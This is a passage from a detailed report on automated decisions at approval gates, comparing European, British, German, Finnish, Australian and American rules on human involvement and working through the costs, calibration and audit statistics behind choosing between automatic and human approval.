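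CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in the Uber suspensions at issue (*Automated decisions*, 2026). Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Both statements could be true if the reviews came after the suspensions. But a driver loses income as soon as the account is suspended, so the decision would still be automated even if a later review reversed it.

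The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package that aims to cut businesses' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, a company could also call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

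Under the 2017 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may be able to show that it needs software to sift them. An employer with 60 applications would struggle to show that today, but might succeed under the Commission's version.

The change to Article 22 is not yet law. An early draft of the member states' position had apparently dropped the redesign of the article, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations on the final text can't start until the European Parliament also has a position, and it had none on 22 October, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A separate part of the package, on the AI Act, has already passed, so a headline about the Omnibus entering into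 force doesn't mean that Article 22 has changed.

### Britain allows automated decisions, with safeguards

Britain has already made a change like the one the Commission proposed. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. (The DUAA is the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made the change.)

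A company may now make significant decisions automatically on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. It must tell people about the decision, let them respond, let them contest it and provide a person who can intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. Uber's blocks would therefore not break these rules merely by being automatic, but Uber would have to offer drivers all four safeguards.

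Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so the definition can change without a new act of Parliament.

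Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, has yet to finish its guidance on automated decisions. It published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as a draft on 31 March and closed the consultation on 29 May (ICO, 2026). On 13 November, its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

A statutory code is to follow, and the ICO will have to take it into account when enforcing the law. The ICO collected evidence on AI agents for the code until 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

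Under the ICO's draft, a rule engine that merely applies rules a person has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type, does not make a "decision", according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. But the draft also doesn't count designing a system as human involvement in its decisions, because the design comes before any real case.

The two positions are compatible for payment cards, where there is nothing to weigh, but harder to reconcile for a system like Robodebt, which also applied rules that people had set. The ICO's draft defines a decision broadly, as an outcome of analysis that may affect a person's rights. That would give the ICO a good answer to a company that argued that such a system makes no decisions and so needs no safeguards. But the final guidance would be more useful if it covered fixed rules applied to uncertain facts.

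### Employers who thought they were only getting support

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO examined how more than 30 employers used automated recruitment tools. Most thought they were using decision support, but *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the resulting report, concludes that in practice they were making solely automated decisions.

The employers typically had a hiring manager look at candidates' scores and choose who went through to the next round. In the ICO's example, the tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. Although the manager clicks the button to reject each red candidate, the ICO treats those rejections as automated decisions.

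The same manager, using the same tool, can therefore make human decisions about some candidates and automated decisions about others. Whether the system is decision support can differ between groups of candidates, so an employer has to ask the question about each group. The employer is least likely to have read the files of the people it rejects.

The law firm Ropes & Gray gives a similar example: a tool screens 500 CVs overnight, and the manager glances at its shortlist of ten and invites them all. The firm thinks this is probably an automated decision under both EU and British law. Spending five minutes on each of the 500 CVs would take the manager about 42 hours, and avoiding that work is the reason for buying the tool.

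In Britain, the employer can instead admit that the tool decides and apply the safeguards. If 5% of the 490 rejected candidates ask for human review, the reviews take about two hours in total, so under the law, being honest about automation takes the employer fairly little time. But the other 95% get no human review, and many people never object, as the low rate of appeals against American health insurers showed.

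The finding also casts doubt on official statistics. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), which assesses the draft's likely effects, reports that only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported making automated decisions in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that the true figure is low because people remain involved. But the employers in the recruitment study used the same label and were mostly wrong, so the true figure is probably higher than 1%.

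### What makes a review meaningful?

Regulators broadly agree that a person must be able to change an automated decision. The ICO asks whether that person can influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A Dutch draft from March 2025 goes a little further, requiring reviewers to have real power to overrule the algorithm and to use that power when a case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

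A company can prove authority with a job description and competence with training records. It is much harder to prove that people use their authority when they should, and the experiments on human sign-off give reason to doubt that they do. Employers in the ICO's study could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when applications piled up.

The most practical list of evidence comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. In its May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, the EDPS asks whether reviewers have a maximum workload per shift and whether anyone checks how they decide without the system's help. It suggests planting anomalies among real cases and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. It also suggests that auditors examine a fixed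 share of past decisions, such as 10%, including both approvals and refusals.

Under other items, reviewers who disagree with the system should be able to halt it entirely without fear of reprisal, and a failure should lead to a search for its causes rather than for someone to blame. Two people should independently check decisions with serious effects.

The checklist is a self-assessment, and the EDPS warns that it isn't a formal test of compliance. The number of boxes a company ticks doesn't establish whether it is within the law. The checklist also sets no pass mark, so an institution that planted 50 flaws as a test and caught ten could truthfully report that it runs such tests. But the EDPS firmly concludes that a system isn't ready for use if it needs frequent human correction to avoid harm, and that adding reviewers is no substitute for repairing it.

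### The AI Act looks at the system

Article 22 concerns individual decisions, while the EU's AI Act mainly regulates AI systems by their purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and assessing creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Choosing which products to launch isn't on the list, so most business gates again fall outside the strictest duties.

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. Software that checks whether a job application includes every required document might qualify.

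A system that profiles people never qualifies for the AI Act's exemption from high-risk status. A tool that scores candidates' suitability is therefore high-risk, and the Act's duties for such tools apply, even if a manager carefully reads every CV before signing off. Under the GDPR, by contrast, that careful review could take the decision outside Article 22.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most uses, however, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each result. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally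 confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties don't apply yet. For the listed uses, they were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as machinery, they now begin on 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, and complying with one law doesn't guarantee compliance with the other.

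### Germany and Finland ask whether the case needs judgement

The laws discussed so far require someone to find out what the reviewer actually did. Some countries instead have a rule for public authorities that depends on the kind of case, much like California's category of ministerial decisions.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine if another legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion over the outcome nor a margin of judgement in applying a vague term. An official can check both conditions by reading the statute. A permit that the authority must grant when a plan meets fixed measurements could qualify if a law allowed automation. Automating a permit that depends on whether a building "suits its surroundings" would be much harder to defend if the law gave officials a margin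 of judgement.

A decision that involves no discretion can still rest on wrong facts, as Robodebt showed. German law partly deals with this by requiring authorities that use automation to consider relevant statements from the applicant that the automatic process would miss. On a tax return, for instance, a taxpayer can write an explanation in a free-text field, which sends the return to an official. Someone who knows their case is unusual can therefore escalate it without relying on the software to detect it.

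Finland adopted general rules on automated decisions in 2023, after a deputy parliamentary ombudsman had criticised those made by the tax authority, partly because it was unclear which officials were responsible for them. A Finnish authority may automate a decision if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. For example, an official could decide whether an applicant's illness is a good reason for missing a deadline, and software could then calculate the payment and issue the decision.

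Finnish law requires the system to follow rules that people wrote in advance. Lawmakers intended this to exclude systems that learn their own rules from data. Individuals must also be able to ask for reconsideration free of charge, unless the authority granted what they asked for. Like American health-insurance rules, Finnish law therefore puts fewer conditions on automatic approvals than on refusals.

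These rules suit gates with precise criteria and would prevent language-model agents from making most final decisions for public authorities. The drawback is that an authority can't automate a judgement even if tests show that software makes it better than officials do. Article 22 doesn't impose this limit if one of its exceptions applies.

### Can there be a decision without a mind?

An Australian court had to decide whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision. Mr Pintarich owed the tax office money, including interest. In 2014 the tax office sent him a template letter offering to settle the debt for a lump sum of about A$839,000, interest included. He paid. The tax office later demanded more interest and said that nobody had decided to waive it.

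In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court's appeal bench agreed with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer who entered the details into the template had not concluded that the interest should be waived, so no decision had been made, even though the letter expressed one. The dissenting judge thought the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to automation, and worried about people who rely on official letters.

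This result is almost the reverse of the SCHUFA judgment, in which the European court treated an automated score as a decision so that the woman it affected would have rights against it. Because the Australian court declined to treat an automated letter as a decision, the man it affected lost what the letter had promised. An applicant who receives an automatic approval could face the same problem if the authority regrets the approval and argues that it never made a decision.

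Australian lawmakers can prevent this by providing that a computer's output counts as an official's decision, and they have done so in several fields, including social security. Authorities that want to automate a gate need such a provision, or another clear legal basis, before the system issues its first approval. *Pintarich* poses less risk to private companies because it concerned a public power rather than an ordinary contract.

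### American rules

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22, and state rules are patchy. The limits that California, Texas and Arizona place on health insurers' refusals are among the strictest, but they cover only that industry.

California's privacy regulator also finalised broader rules on automated decisions in July 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo's overview of automated decision-making. The rules cover significant decisions in fields such as employment, housing and education when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses must give notice before using the technology and, with some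 exceptions, let people opt out.

Since 2023, New York City has used a different test for hiring tools, based on how much weight the employer gives the tool's score. The rules apply if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The employer must then commission a yearly bias audit and tell candidates about the tool. An employer that wants to avoid the rules can claim that managers give the score less weight than the interview, which is hard for an outsider to disprove.

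### One clerk, nine answers

Suppose a clerk receives a score for each person and has formal power to depart from it, but confirms every score within seconds. In the rows on Germany, Finland and Australia, she decides benefit claims for a public authority. In the other rows, she screens job applicants.

| Rule | What the answer depends on | How it treats the clerk who confirms every score |
|---|---|---|
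| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a person takes a real part | Automated decision, prohibited unless a contract, a law or consent allows it |
| SCHUFA judgment | Whether the employer draws strongly on a score from another firm | The firm that calculated the score has made an automated decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Whether human involvement is meaningful | Automated decision, generally allowed with four safeguards |
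| EU AI Act, Articles 6(3) and 14 | What the system is for and whether it profiles people | High-risk system whatever she does; from December 2027 her employer must assign competent overseers |
| Germany, section 35a | Whether a law allows full automation and leaves no discretion | Arguably outside section 35a, because an official took part; if she had discretion, the decision is unlawful because she didn't use it |
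| Finland, 2023 rules | Whether the case needs individual consideration | Her click doesn't count as consideration, and a score learned from data is not a rule written in advance |
| Australia, *Pintarich* | Whether somebody reached a conclusion and expressed it | Probably a valid decision in this sense, if she meant to approve or refuse |
| California, from January 2027 | Whether the reviewer understands the score, weighs other information and can change the result | Automated decision, with notice and usually a right to opt out |
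| New York City, hiring only | How much weight the score has | Covered, because the score is the only criterion |

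## How can the costs of automatic and human approval be compared?

Where the law allows either automatic or human approval, a company has to decide whether human review is worthwhile. A review takes up the reviewer's time and delays the applicant, but it prevents some mistakes. Whether that justifies the time and delay depends on how common the mistakes are, how much damage they do, and how many of them the reviewer finds.

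### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the standard answer in 1970 for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters. Under Chow's rule, a machine that can't read a character should guess only when the expected cost of a wrong guess is lower than the cost of handing the character to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces a branch of machine learning back to this work.

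At a gate, let p be the chance that the system is wrong about a case, L the loss if it is, and h the cost of having a person review the case. Deciding automatically has an expected cost of p × L, so the system should refer the case when p × L is greater than h. If a review costs a fifth of the possible loss, the system should decide only the cases in which it is more than 80% likely to be right. This rule doesn't require an exact value of p. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it treats cases at 88% and 96% alike, because both are above 80%.

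The threshold has to change with the stakes. If a review costs $300, a purchase that could lose the company $3,000 should go to a person when the system's confidence is below 90%, and one that could lose it $300,000 should go when confidence is below 99.9%. A single setting such as "escalate below 90% confidence" is therefore wrong for most purchases. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls a system badly built if nobody can reset its threshold when the stakes change.

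Approvals and refusals may also need different thresholds for human review. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) used a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They assumed that a missed warm day costs 100 times as much as a review and a false alarm three times as much. The model should then refer a prediction of "safe" to a reviewer when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1%, but a prediction of "too warm" only when that chance exceeds 33%.

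### When does a second signature pay?

Chow's rule treats a referral as a fixed cost, as if the person always got the case right. The experiments on sign-off showed that people often get cases wrong. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), which applies the rule to legal cases, warns that referring a case to a person is "not a guaranteed improvement".

Suppose the system has approved a case, and the company is considering a second signature. Let p now be the chance that the approved case is defective, and c the share of such defects that the reviewer catches. Without the signature, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the company pays h and still loses p × (1 − c) × L on average. The signature is therefore worth having when

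p × c × L > h.

If the reviewer catches everything, c is 1 and the condition is Chow's rule again. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives an equivalent condition for reading invoices and bank statements. The condition implies that if c × L is less than h, the company loses money on the review even when it knows that the case is defective.

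Suppose a company has a good system at a gate and receives 1,000 requests, of which 50 are defective. The system misses five of those and wrongly stops 5% of the 950 sound requests, or 47.5 on average. It approves the remaining 907.5 requests, including the five defective ones, so p is about 0.55%. A review costs $300 and catches 20% of the defects the system missed.

Signing every approval then costs $272,250 and prevents one defect, so it pays only if a defect costs the company more than that. A reviewer who caught 80% would lower that threshold to about $68,000, while a system that missed half as many defects would raise it to $543,000.

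Human approval has costs that this calculation leaves out. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of the sound approvals, and each refusal costs the company $5,000, the break-even figure rises to about $317,000. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that the price of a review should also include the delay it causes to everything behind it in the queue. In the simple queue described earlier, with two-hour reviews, each additional review adds a total of about four hours to the waiting times of other files if the reviewer is busy half the time, but 180 hours if she is busy 90% of the time. If each hour of delay costs $5, a $300 review by the busier reviewer costs $1,200 in total. The calculation also leaves out a possible benefit of human approval, since applicants may prepare better files if they know that a person will read them.

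The same arithmetic can compare a system with the people it would replace. Suppose people working alone would miss ten of the 50 defects and a system would miss 15. Ignoring false refusals and the price of the software, keeping the people costs $300,000 and prevents five more defects, which is $60,000 per additional defect prevented. A company that loses $40,000 on a typical defect would lose less money with the less accurate system.

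### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from a simple cost model that if every approval is equally likely to be defective, a company should have people review all of them or none. The exception is when errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next. In the paper's example of this, the expected harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of a review, but the cheapest policy is still to review about a fifth of the actions. A company with several gates in a row may be in the same position, since a false fact accepted at the first gate can cause wrong decisions at later ones.

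Usually, though, some approvals are much more doubtful than others. Suppose the 100 approvals that the system is least sure about contain four of the five missed defects:

| Approvals a person reviews | Cost of review | Defects prevented | Cost per defect prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 907.5 | $272,250 | 1.0 | $272,250 |
| The 100 least certain | $30,000 | 0.8 | $37,500 |
| The other 807.5 | $242,250 | 0.2 | $1,211,250 |

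If each defect causes a loss of $300,000, having a person sign every case looks worthwhile because it saves $27,750 compared with signing none. Reviewing only the 100 uncertain cases saves $210,000 on the same basis. The other 807.5 signatures cost $242,250 and prevent only $60,000 of losses, but the average across all signatures doesn't show this.

The reviewer may also do better work on a short list. One in 25 of these files has a defect, instead of one in 180, so she should miss a smaller share of the defects. The company can also afford to give her more time on each file. If a $600 review catches half the defects, the hundred reviews cost $60,000 and catch two defects, or $30,000 per defect caught.

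*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* proposes adding a cheaper step before human review. A simple program handles the clear cases, a language model rechecks the uncertain ones, and a person gets whatever is still unclear.

All of this gain depends on the system assigning lower confidence to the approvals that are more likely to be wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its mistakes, the hundred files would contain about half a defect on average, and preventing one defect would again cost $272,250.

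### Can the system tell which cases are uncertain?

To pick the hundred most doubtful files, the system only has to rank them correctly. To apply Chow's rule, it must also be well calibrated, which means that when it is 99% sure, about 99% of its answers are right. Suppose a defect costs $50,000, and the review still costs $300 and catches 20% of defects. The review then pays for itself whenever p, the probability of a defect, is above 3%. If the system puts p at 1% when it is really 5%, it approves cases without a $300 review that would have saved $500 on average.

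*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 language models 200 questions and had them state how sure they were. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

Models also differ in how likely an error must be before they escalate a decision to a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models real decisions to predict, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. Each model then chose between acting on its prediction and escalating to a person. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for one model and above 90% for four others. A threshold of 53% makes sense if a review costs almost half as much as a mistake, and one of 90% makes sense if it costs a tenth as much, but the models had not been told either cost.

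The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the comparisons. A company that checks only the overall average can miss errors in these estimates. Overall, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimate was 38 percentage points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of online comments.

When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation, and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. A smaller model that they trained to calculate the costs explicitly made almost no mistakes when it was also given the measured accuracy for that type of case. Without that figure, it was right about 84% of the time. These are small models by now, but the result suggests that a company using any model could measure accuracy separately for each type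 of case and have an ordinary program compare it with the threshold.

Even careful measurements are unreliable for cases unlike those the company measured. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, where the evidence supports either decision, from novel ones, which differ from anything in the training data. A model's confidence is a reasonable guide in ambiguous cases but can be badly wrong in novel ones.

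In the salmon study, Chow's rule referred 31% of days to a reviewer when tested on later years from the same river. Its total cost was equivalent to 0.42 reviews per day, compared with 0.60 for a fully automatic rule tuned to the same costs and 1 for reviewing every day. Yu and colleagues then applied the model to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. The model had become much less accurate but not much less confident, so Chow's rule still referred at most 36% of days. It never had the lowest cost at any of these stations, and at eight of them reviewing every day did. The costs were invented and the simulated reviewer never made a mistake, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact figures.

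A company that doesn't know how well calibrated its system is should assume that it is overconfident. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking by a worker who needs five minutes on average to find a defect. Overestimating the AI's reliability tenfold wastes up to 33 minutes per task, counting missed defects as lost time, while underestimating it tenfold wastes about seven. Lijo also tested AI reviewers on financial briefs with nine figures each. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, the reviewers checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before.

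### Losses that an average hides

The signature condition compares two options, but it doesn't show that either is acceptable. If a defect in the example cost $10 million, a signature would be worth about $11,000 per file, far more than the $300 it costs, so signing would clearly be the better option. But four of the five defects would still get through, causing $40 million in losses.

Lonkar proposes that, before anyone looks at averages, the process owner set a maximum rate for each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount or a missing minus sign. The system may work automatically only if tests show with enough confidence that it stays below every maximum, and a high overall score can't make up for failing one of them. The cost calculation is then needed only to choose among the options that meet the limits.

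Averages are also a poor guide when one loss could end the company. A firm with $2 million in the bank can't treat a 1% chance of losing $10 million as a $100,000 expense, because the loss would put it out of business. A company will sign too few files if it leaves harm to others out of L.

L depends on whether the company can reverse an approval. If it can, a mistake costs only what the company spends to undo it, plus the harm done before anyone notices. When an approval is irreversible, finding the defect a week later does not reduce L. In the example, a defect that costs $400,000 justifies signing every approval, but if a trial period lets the company cancel in time for $20,000, signing every approval is no longer justified.

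One problem with mistakes that occur together is that a blind spot in the system can let through many defects at once. Expected loss doesn't account for this, but a company that could absorb five defects every year might not survive 50 in one year.

The other problem is that a second reviewer may miss the same defects as the first, which can make c far lower than the share she would catch working alone. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the range of joint error for two reviewers with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept 0.5% of the false claims they see, but if their errors overlap as much as possible, both will accept 5%, and the weaker reviewer will catch nothing that the stronger one misses.

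A second AI model used as the signatory is likely to make some of the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Choosing a model from another family may not help much. In tests of 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found that with one method of reading the models' internal states, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families.

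A second model can still be good value because it is cheap. Suppose it costs $3 per file, catches only one of the five missed defects and wrongly flags 5% of the sound approvals. Running it on every approval costs about $2,700, and having a person review the 46 flagged files costs another $13,800. If the reviewer recognises the defect, the company prevents it for about $16,500 instead of $272,250.

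### What does a clean record prove?

A company rarely knows p. Suppose its auditors re-examine 300 approved files and find no mistakes. If the files are independent, the chance of finding no mistakes in n files is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, or 1% for 300 files, which is the highest rate consistent with the audit at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons, who may otherwise conclude too much from a series of operations without a death.

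So finding no errors in 300 files doesn't rule out an error rate of almost 1%. In the example, where about 0.55% of approvals are defective, an audit of 300 would find no defects about 19% of the time.

Low rates take many audits to establish. Lonkar calculates that showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean cases. If the company in the example receives its 1,000 requests over a year, it would have to audit every approval for more than three years. Lijo uses the same calculation to work out how many audits are needed to justify ending checks. In one of Lijo's examples, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are defective, and showing that takes 352 audits without a failure.

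The files must also be independent, which real files often aren't. Lonkar gives the example of a batch of invoices that all use one supplier's template. If 300 files come from ten suppliers, and each supplier's files are either all sound or all defective, the audit effectively covers ten cases. Finding no errors in ten cases is consistent with an error rate of up to 26%.

A comparison of average costs needs the company's best estimate of p. The upper limit is the right number for judging whether a system stays within a safety limit, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it in the cost sum can lead to worse decisions. After 300 clean audits the upper limit is 1%, and with that value for p, signing every file in the example appears to pay once a defect costs more than $150,000. A company that loses $200,000 per defect would then sign every file, spending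 $300 per file to save about $220.

### The hours that stay with people

A system that handles 80% of cases removes less than 80% of the human work. Canale sets out the hours that remain, which people spend deciding the cases sent to them, doing any checks on the rest, correcting mistakes, and maintaining the system.

The cases that go to people are usually the difficult ones. Suppose 1,000 cases used to take 1,000 hours, and the hardest 200 took twice as long as the average, or 400 hours in total. If the system passes those 200 on without a usable record, specialists have to reconstruct what it did, and each case may take 50% longer. The 200 cases would then take 600 hours, so automating the other 800 would save at most 400 hours, or 40% of the original total. If each of those 800 also needed a 15-minute signature, that would take another 200 hours and reduce the saving to at most 20%.

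Canale applies the account to an invented organisation with 140 full-time reviewers. About 23% of cases still go to people, and these account for 47% of the original work. If the system halves the effort these cases take, the organisation needs about 44 people. If the effort rises by half, and checking, rework and upkeep are heavy, it needs 169, more than it had originally. The share of automated cases is the same in both scenarios. Canale predicts that this kind of work will need at least 80% fewer people by 2033, but none of the paper's four scenarios shows a reduction that large.

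Upkeep matters most at gates with few cases. In another of Canale's invented examples, each of two gates needs 66 hours of support a month. Automation cuts total monthly human work from 2,280 hours to 820 at the gate with 95 reviews a month, but raises it from 120 hours to 174 at the gate with five.

Hours alone are a misleading measure of success, because a harmful mistake that nobody notices takes no time to correct. A system that approved everything would score very well on this measure. Canale therefore counts a reduction in hours as a saving only if the quality of the reviews stays the same, so the company has to measure missed defects as well as hours.

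## Where should the boundary lie, and how should it be moved?

A cost comparison can show that people shouldn't review every case at a gate. The organisation still has to choose which decisions to hand to a system, and how to hand them over so that the system's mistakes can be found before it runs at full scale. Most views on where the boundary belongs are close to one of four positions.

### Four positions

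The most cautious position is that a person should approve every consequential case. Luis Branco and most of the other project managers in the online discussion held some version of this view, mainly because they wanted somebody to be accountable. The best objection is that people who must approve everything tend to stop examining what they approve. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call this "approval fatigue", where users get so many permission requests that they click "approve" by reflex.

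Outsiders can rarely tell whether an official reviewed a decision or approved it by reflex. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, leaves every refusal to an officer, and it told Daily Hive that AI makes no final decisions. But the lawyer Mario Bellissimo told Daily Hive about a case in which the reasons for a refusal had the same timestamp as the processing of the application. The matching times may only show when an officer saved the file, but the applicant has no way to find out.

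A more flexible view is that automation should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Canadian federal departments use the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* to give each automation project one of four impact levels, and higher levels require more safeguards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's older edition of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* described the effects of decisions on a scale from "reversible and brief" to "irreversible and perpetual". Every project above the lowest level needs a review by at least one expert, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

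Huang and Zhou apply the same idea to individual actions by AI agents. Software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then approves anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. A purchasing department could similarly block orders from sanctioned suppliers, approve other orders below €5,000, and have a manager decide the rest.

Sorting cases by risk requires somebody to judge the risk before the review, but the review is often what reveals it. For example, a reviewer may discover that a seemingly trivial €3,000 add-on can read the payroll. Small approvals also add up. Forty orders of €4,900 from one supplier come to €196,000, although each is below the limit. Huang and Zhou recognise that individually safe actions can be dangerous together, and recommend overall limits such as budget caps.

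German and Finnish law take a third position, in which software may apply clear rules and people keep the decisions that need judgement. Caroline Nesland's proposal for Norwegian building permits does the same. An organisation can sort its gates this way by reading the criteria, without first measuring error rates. The best objection comes from Robodebt, where the rule was clear but relied on the wrong facts.

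The boldest position is that the system should decide while people write its rules, audit its decisions and hear appeals. Dubai's plan for villa permits is close to this. So is Canale's proposal, which would let software take over a review if it has access to the facts the policy requires, its reviews are good enough across the whole range of cases it will handle, and a valid mandate covers its actions. The best objection is that auditors and appeal panels see a mistake only after it has taken effect, which is acceptable when the mistake is a subscription the company can cancel but not when it causes a building to collapse.

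A workable boundary uses something from all four positions. The system is likely to reach the right answer when the rules are clear and the facts are reliable, and reversibility limits the damage when it is wrong. Audits and appeals can find mistakes. A person should approve cases where finding a mistake afterwards would be too late.

An organisation can move the boundary by making mistakes less harmful as well as by improving the system. Huang and Zhou give the example of a coding tool that can work without asking permission because it runs inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can damage. A trial period or a spending cap similarly limits the loss from a bad purchase.

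### Approve but not refuse, stop but not release

The boundary can also depend on the outcome of a case. IRCC's automated systems can't refuse an application or recommend a refusal, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*. They do make "some positive decisions on routine cases" (IRCC, *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies*). IRCC (2022), for example, described a tool that could find applicants eligible to extend a visit. An officer then decided whether they remained admissible to Canada and made the final decision.

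This arrangement protects applicants from an automatic refusal, but the system can still influence who gets refused. According to a study reported in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, automated sorting shapes outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal. Officers may also become suspicious of the files the software leaves to them, like the clinicians in the earlier health-insurance example. IRCC trains its officers to avoid this.

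Mixing some approved requests in with the referred ones would probably work better than training alone. In the insurance example, software approved 800 requests and referred 200 to clinicians, who should have approved half. If the insurer also sent the clinicians 80 of the 800 sound requests, without marking them, the clinicians should approve 180 of 280 files, or 64%. They would have less reason to treat a referral as a warning, and their decisions on the extra 80 would help check the software.

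Some gates should block automatically but leave approval to a person. Suppose a system checks software updates for hospital infusion pumps, which control how fast a drug enters a patient's blood. If an update fails a test, the system should block it at once. If it passes every test, an engineer should still decide whether to release it, because a wrong release could give patients a dangerous dose, while a wrong block usually only keeps hospitals on the old version for a few more days.

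To find the safer side of a gate, an organisation can compare what happens if a case goes through wrongly with what happens if it waits:

| Gate | If the case wrongly goes through | If the case wrongly waits | What the system may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a routine medical scan | The insurer pays for an unnecessary scan | A patient waits for a diagnosis | Approve |
| Ordinary update to an infusion pump | Patients may get a wrong dose | Hospitals keep the old version | Stop |
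| Weekly benefit payment | The agency pays too much | Someone can't pay the rent | Pay |
| Payment to a supplier's new bank account | The money may go to a thief | The supplier waits a day | Hold |
| Security fix during an attack | Computers may crash | Attackers keep their access | Call a person immediately |

Two of these gates release money. Paying is the safer action for the benefit claim, because the claimant needs the money this week. Holding is safer for the supplier payment, because the supplier can wait for someone to phone and confirm the new account. But a hold would do harm if a small supplier needed the money to pay its staff tomorrow, so holds need a short deadline for a person to review them.

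Both approving and blocking the security fix can cause harm. Virginia Tech's *Operational Change Management Standard* puts such cases in a separate category, emergency change. Technical staff whose jobs include the authority to make emergency changes act immediately, limit the change to what the emergency requires, and document it afterwards. A system that could block changes but not approve them would do real harm here unless it also alerted those staff.

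### Approving a class of cases in advance

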